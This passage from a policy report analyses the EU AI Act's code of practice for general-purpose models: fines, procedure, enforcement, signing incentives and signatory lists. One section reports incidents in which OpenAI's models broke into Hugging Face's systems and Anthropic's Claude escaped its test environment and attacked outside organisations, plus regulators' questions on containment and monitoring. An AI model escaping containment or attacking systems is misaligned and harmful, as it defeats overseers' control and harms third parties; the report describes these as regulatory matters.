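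The Act doesn't require the commitments to reduce the fine. It refers to commitments a company has made, whereas the mitigating factor Orrick describes depends on whether the company keeps them. The difference could matter for a company that signed and then did little. Read literally, Article 101 would require the Commission to consider that company's commitments, but the Commission could reasonably conclude that they made the infringement worse, because the company failed to do what it had promised.

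A signatory that had mostly followed the code would be in a better position. Suppose it had carried out its risk assessments and security measures but had evaluated one model too late. It could cite its commitments and its record of keeping them as evidence that the lapse was isolated. It might also argue that it had not been negligent, which would remove the basis for a fine. That argument would be weaker if the code's deadline for the evaluation had been clear.

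Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation contains a percentage discount or a formula. A company with a turnover of €20 billion knows that its fine cannot exceed €600 million, but it can't work out how much signing would reduce a fine below that limit. The EU courts could provide some guidance, because they have unlimited jurisdiction over these fines. Judges can therefore replace the Commission's figure with their own, as well as check whether its decision was lawful. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

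### What the procedural rules add

The implementing regulation does not mention codes of practice and gives signatories no separate procedure, extra time or exemption from any stage. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The regulation does make the process more predictable for everyone. Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Once it has the findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file, and it then receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential material removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, but they may not share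 what they read, even with the company that hired them.

The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if it continued, the day it ended. Requests for information, requests for model access and invitations to a structured dialogue all restart the period, so a company cannot count on a long, friendly exchange with the AI Office to use it up. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends before the EU courts. For example, if an infringement ended on 1 September 2026 and the Commission requested information on 1 March 2028, the deadline for a fine would move from September 2031 to March 2033. Further requests could extend it to September 2036.

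If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them if, for instance, the company supplied misleading information, broke commitments the Commission had made binding, or has a model whose systemic risks have changed significantly. Breaking a commitment in the code is not among the regulation's examples, but the same conduct might also infringe the Act and lead to new proceedings.

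### A first year of dialogue

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, to clarify questions and improve how companies assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission described these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and expected to continue or even intensify them after August, using its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

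An outside account supports this description. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer, founded Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the approach before August as "very cooperative". He is well informed because he saw it first-hand while acting for providers, but he also sells compliance services and works with the AI Office on clients' behalf.

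The dialogues fit the promise of good faith, but they don't show that signatories received better treatment. The Commission noted that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the code and were implementing it, but it did not limit the dialogues to signatories or describe a harsher approach to other providers. It also had no power to fine anyone that year, so its patience is weaker evidence than what it did once it could impose fines.

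### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the approximate timing in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

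Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protected their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with external safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

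The Commission sent a second group of requests, about copyright, to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. By 1 September, the French financial site Boursorama had reported that Virkkunen was ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply (*Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

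The security questions did not go to every provider because, Virkkunen told Euractiv, the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. This is the closest thing to evidence for the promise of fewer requests, and it matches the FAQ's description of how a company that has already explained itself faces fewer formal questions. But Virkkunen referred to dialogue, not to signing. A company could talk to the AI Office regularly without signing, and signing does not guarantee that it will.

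The copyright requests are even less useful for comparing the two groups. Companies could receive one for failing to publish the training summary, so a signatory could have followed the Copyright chapter perfectly and still received a request for the same reason as any other company.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considered misleading given the questions they contained. The questions showed that the AI Office expected companies to have used the previous year to check whether their models were covered, prepare their documentation and appoint a representative. It also expected them to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

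According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine. This suggests that officials intend to escalate gradually. But Article 101 does not distinguish between a first and a second request, so a company would be unwise to treat the first as optional.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The most serious use of the new powers so far has involved two signatories. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the whole code a year earlier.

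The companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Euronews report, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Virkkunen told the Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

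According to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The timing is uncertain because Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

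It is also unclear whether the Act applies to the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers them. People who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models were already on the market, and on whether the Commission bases its case on the tests or on the companies' wider duty to manage systemic risk.

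The code complicates this argument for signatories, because their commitments cover risks that arise while a model is still in development. If the exemption applied, the Commission could find that a company had not followed the code in its testing and still be unable to fine it. The promised focus on whether signatories follow the code would then bring their testing more scrutiny than the Act alone might justify.

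### Whether signatories have received better treatment

The public record does not show that the Commission has treated signatories and non-signatories differently. The Commission has not published a list of the companies that received requests, so outsiders can't compare how often each group had to answer or how detailed the questions were. Virkkunen listed the closeness of previous dialogue, missing training summaries and unanswered informal questions as reasons for choosing recipients, but not whether a company had signed the code.

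The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic show that signing doesn't prevent formal requests, even when the company has also handed over documents voluntarily. Signing may still have helped them. Both companies had disclosed serious incidents, which would have drawn the Commission's attention anyway, and the Commission might have asked a non-signatory for more or moved to an evaluation sooner. A fair comparison would need a non-signatory with a similar incident and a public account of how the Commission responded.

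Signing may benefit companies indirectly. Companies that follow the code give the AI Office information regularly, which probably leads to closer dialogue, and Virkkunen has confirmed that close dialogue spared some companies a formal request in August. If so, the benefit comes from the contact, and a company that signed without maintaining it would gain little. A non-signatory that put the same effort into explaining itself might get much of the same benefit.

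### What a small AI Office can deliver

How much these promises are worth also depends on the AI Office's staffing. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July 2026, and by October the Commission was being criticized for the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The office has some outside help. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts would support enforcement and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had become the office's lead scientific adviser. It also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on general-purpose models and want to report a provider. Employees and customers can therefore alert a small office to problems it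 would not have found by itself, including a signatory's failure to keep its commitments.

The AI Office is short of staff, which gives it a practical reason to keep its promise to focus on whether signatories follow the code. Officials can check many companies faster against one familiar document than against a different set of measures at each. Signatories can therefore more easily predict what officials will ask, whether or not a court would enforce the FAQ.

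The same shortage weakens the warning to everyone else. The office can send requests with little effort, but it needs skilled people to read the replies and evaluate models. If it can't follow up, companies outside the code may not face many more requests than signatories do, which would make avoiding requests a weak reason to sign. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, about two months after sending the requests. That may be due as much to the difficulty of the cases as to a lack of staff, but it suggests that two large investigations could take up a good part of the office's capacity.

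Predictable questions are also less valuable to a careful company if nobody checks the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims, such as those about computing power and evaluation results. Without that capacity, the AI Office may see little difference between a signatory that spends heavily on following the code and one that only writes convincing reports.

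The AI Office has few staff, so it is likely to concentrate on companies that have had a public incident, as it did in the autumn of 2026. A signatory can predict fairly well what the office will ask, because the code sets out most of the topics. The timing is much harder to predict, since it may depend on an accident, a whistleblower or a news report.

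## Weighing the reasons to sign

Lenient enforcement can only partly explain why companies sign the code. The Commission's promises of leniency are vague, and 26 companies had signed in full by early August 2025, a year before it could fine anyone. A signatory accepts detailed commitments on matters that the AI Act leaves open, so it presumably expects something in return. It may want to avoid stricter rules, save on legal work, reassure customers or influence how officials interpret the Act. Some of these benefits go only to signatories, but others go to every provider once the code exists and so give any one company little reason to sign.

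### Forestalling stricter rules

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models why companies restrain themselves before a government makes them. In the model, polluting companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law. If the companies have already cut enough, a law would bring citizens too little extra benefit to justify a campaign.

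Suppose a strict law would be worth €10 million to citizens and a campaign for it would cost them €4 million. Voluntary emissions cuts worth just over €6 million to them would keep them from campaigning, so the companies would have no reason to offer more. The three economists tested their theory on toxic emissions in American states. Companies cut emissions more in states where more residents belonged to conservation groups, which made new regulation a more serious threat.

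Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe's paper and plastics industries. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), they found that the threat of legislation was an important reason for companies to regulate themselves. The "shadow" in the title is the government's ability to step in if the industry does too little.

By the time work on the code began, companies could no longer prevent the AI Act, but they could still influence its details. They also had good reason to help produce a code they could accept, since the Commission could otherwise have imposed common rules. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, report that industry opposed strict measures on copyright and risk, and that companies repeatedly said they might not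 sign. The third draft made significant concessions to them on copyright, and the final version dropped a protection for whistleblowers. Industry did not get everything it wanted, since the drafters kept the requirement for outside evaluation of models with systemic risk.

This is roughly what the theory predicts, but it better explains why companies took part in the drafting than why they signed. The Commission assessed the text and not the number of signatures, so a company could help to soften the code, decline to sign it and still escape the common rules, which economists call free-riding. Meta refused to sign and is as safe from common rules as Google, which signed.

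The largest developers were less able to free-ride on other companies' signatures. If none of them had signed, the Commission could hardly have claimed that the code was working, and it would have had a strong argument for binding rules. A signature from Google or OpenAI therefore helped protect the voluntary approach, while one from a small start-up made almost no difference.

Companies also sign pledges when no law is imminent. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point White House plan on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Duball wrote that the United States would stick to self-regulation, and Euronews drew a contrast with the EU in its headline, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact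 lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms for their models, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call was too weak.

Companies may still have signed the White House commitments to keep legislation away, or because signing was an easy way to please a president. Whatever their motives, Meta's signature suggests that it does not object to voluntary commitments as such. The EU code is more detailed, and a regulator that can impose fines monitors whether signatories follow it.

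### Working out what the Act requires

Article 55 is so brief that, without the code, a company would have to decide for itself which risks to cover, how to test for them and what evidence to keep, and then guess whether the AI Office would agree. The code settles many of these questions in advance, so the European Commission offered signatories "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

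The code is public, so a company can use it as a guide without signing. Signing saves a company the work of justifying a different approach, including the gap analysis (a point-by-point comparison with the code) that the Commission suggests to non-signatories. The Commission also expects to need more detail from them about changes they make to a model over its lifetime.

How much signing saves a company depends on how far its practices already differ from the code. If they are nearly the same, the gap analysis is short, so signing saves little, but it also requires few changes. If they are very different, signing spares the company a long and uncertain legal argument to defend its practices, but the company has to change a great deal to follow the code. The saving is probably most valuable to a company that has not yet settled on its methods, because it can adopt the code's instead of paying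 to design its own.

### Reusing work the company already does

Several of the largest developers had safety frameworks before the code existed. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI promised to publish documents describing how they would manage severe risks from their models. A company with such a framework already employs people who test models for dangerous capabilities, and can adapt much of their documentation for the AI Office.

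Signing also adds only part of the work of following the code, because the AI Act's duties bind the company either way. The extra work consists of measures the company would not otherwise take. For an established developer, these might include assigning responsibilities in the way Commitment 8 requires or giving outside evaluators more access than it had planned. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk has even less to add, since it needs only two of the three chapters.

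Large developers can now also use the same documents under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state.

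| Task | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how the company manages severe risks | Safety and Security Framework, sent to the AI Office | Frontier AI framework, published |
| Report on a particular model | Model Report, sent to the AI Office | Transparency report, published |
| Report serious incidents | To the AI Office | To California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Computation threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |

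A company cannot send the same file to both regulators, because they define the risks differently. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by whether a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's systemic risks also include threats to fundamental rights and to society. The company would still save effort, because one team could run one set of tests and write up the results twice.

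Most of the large developers announced whether they would sign the code two months before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so they could not have relied on it as settled law. SB 53 matters more to a company deciding now, but it is only partly a reason to sign. Reusing a Californian framework also lowers the cost of compliance for a company that refuses to sign, which can send the framework to the AI Office as part of its case that it complies by alternative means.

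### Customers, investors and rivals

A business that builds a product on another company's model depends on that company's compliance, because the product might stop working if the Commission restricted or recalled the model. Few customers can inspect a developer's risk assessments, but anyone can check whether it is on the Commission's list of signatories. Signing may therefore help a provider answer questions from corporate buyers, especially banks, hospitals and public bodies, which tend to have formal purchasing procedures. Investors also have an interest in compliance, since a fine or a forced withdrawal would reduce the value of their shares.

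No published study has measured whether signatories of the code win more customers or raise money more cheaply. The advantage probably also changes as more companies sign. The first signatory stands out, but once most of the large developers have signed, the companies that haven't are the ones that draw questions. When Google announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign, it said it was joining other companies, including American ones. By then, not signing would have put Google in a small minority.

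Signing may also help a careful company against less careful competitors. Safety testing takes staff, computing power and time, so a developer that does a lot of it is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. A common code reduces that disadvantage among the companies that sign. Companies that do not sign have no duty to follow the code, but the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with it, so they may have to justify any weaker practice. As more companies adopt the code, it becomes harder to argue that much less demanding measures are adequate.

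A large company may also welcome detailed requirements because smaller competitors will find them harder to afford. The Act limits this effect for the Safety and Security chapter, which matters only to providers of the most advanced models, and few of those providers are small.

### A voice in later interpretation

The code leaves many questions open, and signatories have a forum to discuss them with the regulator. The AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026 to help companies apply the code consistently, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The AI Office chairs it, and published rules govern its procedure and list its members.

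The CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the fourth meeting, on 17 July, where officials discussed how information about the real-world use of models could help companies assess systemic risk. This information could supplement the tests that developers run before release. Officials also discussed transparency about web crawling, the automated collection of online material, and about how developers handle copyright holders' refusals to let others mine their work.

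These discussions could affect costs considerably. For example, if the AI Office began to expect developers to analyse large samples of user conversations, a company would want to explain early what that would involve and which privacy rules might prevent it.

A place on the taskforce is the benefit most clearly tied to signing of those discussed so far. Its value is uncertain because the AI Office chairs the meetings and decides how to enforce the Act. Companies outside the taskforce can still talk to officials, and the largest would probably get a hearing anyway. A small signatory may gain more, because it would otherwise have few opportunities to meet the people who supervise it.

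### What the companies said in July 2025

Five of the best-known signatories announced or signalled their decisions within three weeks of the code's publication. Mistral was the first leading developer to agree to sign and OpenAI the second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

OpenAI made its signature conditional on approval by the AI Board. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company wrote that signing "reinforces" safety and transparency measures it already had. It listed its Preparedness Framework (first published in 2023 and updated in April 2025), the system cards that describe each major model, and a network of outside experts who test its models. This is an explicit version of the low-cost argument, although OpenAI presented it as evidence of leadership and did not mention cost.

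Most of OpenAI's announcement was about business in Europe. The company said EU countries were among its largest markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. On the same day, it launched a European programme that included data centres, education and partnerships with governments. It had already expressed interest in joining consortiums for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". A company seeking public contracts and a role in publicly supported infrastructure has an interest in good relations with the Commission and national governments. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for signing, but it chose to announce the programme and the signing together.

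Anthropic gave the fullest explanation in terms of safety. It believed the industry needed transparency rules that hold companies accountable for documenting how they identify, assess and reduce risks. It wrote that the code establishes a "baseline" through frameworks that build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models. A baseline applies to competitors too, so this comes close to the argument about rivals. Anthropic called the frameworks "mandatory", although only signatories commit to them. It also wanted the rules to remain flexible, and noted that it had revised its own policy several times as it learned from experience.

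Google signed despite reservations, which it set out in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. It hoped the code would promote access to secure, first-rate AI tools in Europe, but remained concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. It still signed every chapter, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported. Google promised to work with the AI Office to keep the code proportionate, and probably judged that it could argue for this more effectively as a signatory.

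Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in an interview on 18 July that he thought it "likely" the company would sign but still needed to read the documents, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement. This supports the idea that companies sign partly for access to the regulator, but Smith spoke before the decision was made, and his remarks do not fully explain it.

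Mistral's motives are harder to establish. It had reservations about the AI Act, and in early July 2025 it had joined other European companies in asking the EU to postpone key parts of the law for two years. Two explanations for its signing are possible, though both are inferences. Its home market is in the EU, so it could not easily have avoided the Act by keeping its models out of Europe. It may also have valued being the first signatory while its larger American competitors were undecided.

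| Company | Reasons it gave | Reasons that outsiders can infer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The code reinforces its existing safety practices and could support AI development in Europe | Good relations with governments that it wants as customers and partners |
| Anthropic | Transparency, accountability and a baseline for the industry | Competitors would share costs that it already bears |
| Google | Access to good AI tools in Europe | Influence over the parts it dislikes, and avoiding the minority outside the code |
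| Microsoft | A wish to be supportive | Closer contact with the AI Office, whose engagement it welcomed |
| Mistral | No detailed explanation | Reliance on the EU market, and publicity from signing first |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not mention smaller fines or fewer requests for information in their announcements, though observers expected signatories to receive both. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies have little reason to tell the public that they hope for gentler treatment if they break the law, so their silence does not show that this hope did not influence their decisions to sign.

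For American companies, signing also carried a political risk. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing them to sign. The accusation was legally wrong, since signing is voluntary and Meta had declined. But a company that pleased the Commission by signing could still annoy the US administration. Other large American developers signed anyway, which suggests that they considered the benefits substantial or did not expect the administration's annoyance to hurt them much.

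### Who has signed and who has left the list

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the full code, down from 26 in early August 2025. Both lists also included xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| On the original list and still there (18) | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |
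| Added later (3) | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
| Signed one chapter (1) | xAI |
| On the original list but no longer there (8) | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |

By April 2026 the list had grown to 28 full signatories, including Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and a company called re-inventa, which appeared on the list when Re-AuditIA disappeared from it. By 1 August, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began, there were 21, according to European Commission records. Eight of the April names were no longer listed, and one new name, AI Studio Delta, had been added.

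The Commission has not explained the change on its signatory page, but the timing suggests a connection with enforcement. Signing had brought small organisations free publicity in 2025, but from August 2026 it would prompt officials to check whether they were following the code. Since signatories can withdraw at any time, some may have decided to leave while it was easy.

Alternatively, the Commission may have removed organisations that the code did not apply to. Its rules let "potential future" providers sign, so an organisation could join without having released a general-purpose model. Some of the eight may never have become providers, in which case they had nothing to gain from the code and the AI Office had nothing to supervise. A name may also disappear without a withdrawal, because the Commission publishes signatories' names only with their consent. For the same reason, there could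 be more than 21 signatories.

None of the eight was a leading developer, so the fall from 26 to 21 signatories reduced the code's coverage of the most advanced models very little, if at all. The fall shows that the number of signatories is a poor measure of support, because a list with fewer organisations but three more active model developers could cover more of the market.

### The AI Pact and the labelling code

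Before the code, the Commission had tried a simpler voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, in which companies pledged to start preparing for the AI Act before its duties applied. The core pledges were to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to count as high-risk and improve employees' understanding of AI. More than a hundred companies had signed by September 2024, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

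Pact members gained publicity and contact with the Commission, but their pledges had no legal role in demonstrating compliance. The pledges also required little extra work, because a company preparing for the Act would have done most of what it pledged anyway. The code is more demanding and offers a legal benefit in return. A company that signed the pact for the sake of its reputation might therefore reasonably hesitate to sign the code.

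The code on labelling AI-generated content, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is a closer comparison. It covers the Act's rules on marking artificial images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them, and on telling people when they are looking at a deepfake. More than 180 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That is over eight times as many as had signed the code for general-purpose models.

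Much of the difference between the two totals comes from who can sign. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* opens the labelling code to providers of generative AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use those systems professionally. Suppliers of watermarking and detection tools can also sign the section on marking, even though the underlying duty does not bind them directly. Signing advertises these suppliers to the companies that need their products. Far fewer companies develop general-purpose models, so the totals are a poor guide to which code is more attractive.

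The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* lists much the same advantages as the Commission promised for the first code. Legal certainty matters more under the labelling code, however, because national market surveillance authorities assess whether non-signatories' labelling measures are adequate. A company operating across the EU might therefore have to defend its own approach in several countries. With a recognised code, it can cite one set of practices everywhere. Providers of general-purpose models don't have this problem because they deal only with the AI Office.

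Signing the labelling code early also carried little risk. The Commission asked companies to submit forms by 27 July, before it had finished assessing the code, but it made the signatures conditional on a positive assessment. Companies could sign the section for providers, the section for deployers or both, but they could not pick individual commitments.

OpenAI explained its support for the labelling code much as it had explained its decision in 2025. It had been adding C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, to images from DALL-E 3 since 2024, and had later improved its marking and detection methods. It had also helped draft the code. In both cases, OpenAI was committing largely to work it had already begun.

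### An illustrative decision

A company can use a simple calculation to see which of these reasons matter most to it. All the figures below, including the probabilities, are invented, because nobody knows how signing affects the risk of a fine.

Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, so that the maximum fine is 3% of this, or €60 million. Its lawyers think that a fine, if one came, would probably be about €12 million. They put the chance of a fine in a given year at 5% if the company stays out of the code and 3% if it signs and adheres. Signing then saves an expected €0.24 million a year:

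€12 million × (5% − 3%) = €0.24 million

The company also earns €400 million a year in the EU, or about €33.3 million a month. It fears that legal doubts could delay the launch of its next model by a month. The Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the delay would probably come from the company's own caution or from questions that it wanted to settle first. If signing makes such a delay two percentage points less likely, and a delay would cost the company a full month of EU revenue, the expected benefit is about €0.67 million:

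(€400 million ÷ 12) × 2% ≈ €0.67 million

The two benefits total €0.91 million. Almost three quarters of that comes from the launch, though companies' lawyers may spend more time discussing fines. The total depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Benefit from fines | Benefit from launch timing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0.24 million | €0.67 million | €0.91 million |
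| The likely fine is the €60 million maximum | €1.20 million | €0.67 million | €1.87 million |
| Signing lowers the chance of a fine only to 4.5% | €0.06 million | €0.67 million | €0.73 million |
| The company later recovers three quarters of the delayed revenue | €0.24 million | €0.17 million | €0.41 million |
| Signing makes a delay one point more likely | €0.24 million | −€0.33 million | −€0.09 million |

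The last row describes a real possibility. Torchio and Goodger note that signatories must give the AI Office their full Model Report by the time they release a model, so a company that finished its tests late might have to delay the launch. Google has raised a similar worry about steps that slow approvals. A company should therefore ask its engineers whether the code's procedures fit their release schedule before its lawyers assign any value to faster launches.

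The assumption about lost revenue is also generous. Existing customers would probably keep paying for the old model during a month's delay, and the company would save some of the cost of running the new one. If the delay affected only new sales, the benefit could be a small fraction of €0.67 million.

The company then subtracts the cost of signing, which is whatever it spends on the code beyond what it would spend to comply by other means. If it has a mature safety framework, the extra cost might be €0.3 million a year, and signing would leave it €0.61 million better off. If it had to reorganise its management and hire outside evaluators, the extra cost might be €2 million, and it would lose €1.09 million. Savings on legal work would reduce the extra cost in either case. The extra cost can therefore determine by itself whether the company gains from signing. The company can also estimate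 this cost more reliably than the other numbers, by comparing its current practices with the code line by line.

If signing the code raised EU sales by just 0.25%, it would bring in €1 million a year, more than the combined benefit from fines and launch timing in the base case. The company could test this assumption by asking its sales staff how often buyers raise the code and whether any contract has depended on it. If buyers never mention it, the company should assume that signing adds no sales.

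A small provider would gain much less from signing. With a hundredth of the turnover, EU revenue and likely fine, and the same probabilities, its expected benefit would be about €9,000 a year, which would pay for only a few days of legal advice. Signing would be worthwhile only if its customers cared about the code or its practices already matched it. It could also reduce the cost by signing only the chapters that apply to its models.

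## Signing only some chapters

A provider can sign only one or two of the code's chapters. It can then use those chapters as evidence of compliance, but must show by other means that it meets the duties the other chapters cover. xAI was the only company listed as signing this way on the Commission's list of September 2026.

### What Article 56(7) allows

Article 56(7) of the AI Act provides for partial adherence only by providers whose models pose no systemic risk. They may limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, unless they "declare explicitly their interest to join the full code". They lose nothing by leaving out the Safety and Security chapter, because Article 55 doesn't apply to them. The Commission's list doesn't show which of the smaller signatories have taken on that chapter, so a customer can't assume that every company on it has made safety commitments.

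The European Commission lets providers whose models fall outside the Safety and Security chapter volunteer for it if they specify which models they will apply it to. A company might do this if it expected its next model to cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations and wanted to practise on a smaller one.

Article 56(7) doesn't cover the reverse case, in which a provider of a model with systemic risk wants to sign only the safety chapter. A strict reader could infer that lawmakers made one exception and expected everyone else to accept the whole code.

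The European Commission takes a more generous view. It warns in its FAQ that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's help in demonstrating compliance "in that respect", which implies that the company keeps that help for the chapters it signs.

### Whether there is one code or three

The legal value of a partial signature depends on whether the three chapters form one code or three. If they are separate codes, a company can adhere fully to one and rely on it. If they are parts of a single code, a company that accepts only one part has arguably not adhered to an approved code. xAI would then have to prove compliance with Article 55 by alternative means as well, and its signature would bring no legal benefit.

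The law professor who helped draft the Copyright chapter raised this question and found evidence on both sides. The Commission referred to a single code throughout the drafting, and each final chapter mentions "this Code of Practice". The signature form commits a company to "follow the Code of Practice" and reserves, for a limited period, a right to opt out of signing it.

However, the Commission published the chapters as three documents by different authors. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who wrote the Safety and Security chapter describe it as a way to comply with "one subset" of the Act's duties for model providers. The chapters also apply to different groups of providers, as the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already set out.

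The professor concluded that there are in practice three codes, because the Commission lets companies sign individual chapters. If it accepts xAI signing only the Safety and Security chapter, an option Article 56(7) does not mention, it should also accept a company that signs only the Transparency chapter or only the Copyright chapter.

The Court of Justice may never decide whether signing only some chapters is valid. A company that has signed one chapter has no reason to argue that its signature is invalid, and the Commission has no reason to challenge a practice it announced itself. A dispute would be likely only if the Commission changed its position. The company could then point to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which contain the same sentence on opting out, and demand reasons for the change.

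### Why xAI signed one chapter

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company wrote that the Act and the code each had a part that promoted AI safety, but that other parts were very harmful to innovation. It considered the copyright provisions too broad, as LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety* reported. Google had similar worries about copyright and signed every chapter anyway.

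xAI's announcement explains its rejection of the Copyright chapter better than its rejection of the Transparency chapter. A later court case suggests a possible reason for the second. In December 2025 xAI sued California's attorney general over AB 2013, a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their disclosures and not sued. A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI, and the company asked an appeals court on 18 November 2026 to reverse that decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their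 training data?*

The same objection is weaker for the Transparency chapter. The documentation it covers goes to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model, whereas California requires publication. Article 53 requires the information anyway, so by not signing the chapter, xAI avoided only a commitment to record it in the way the code sets out.

### What xAI has done since

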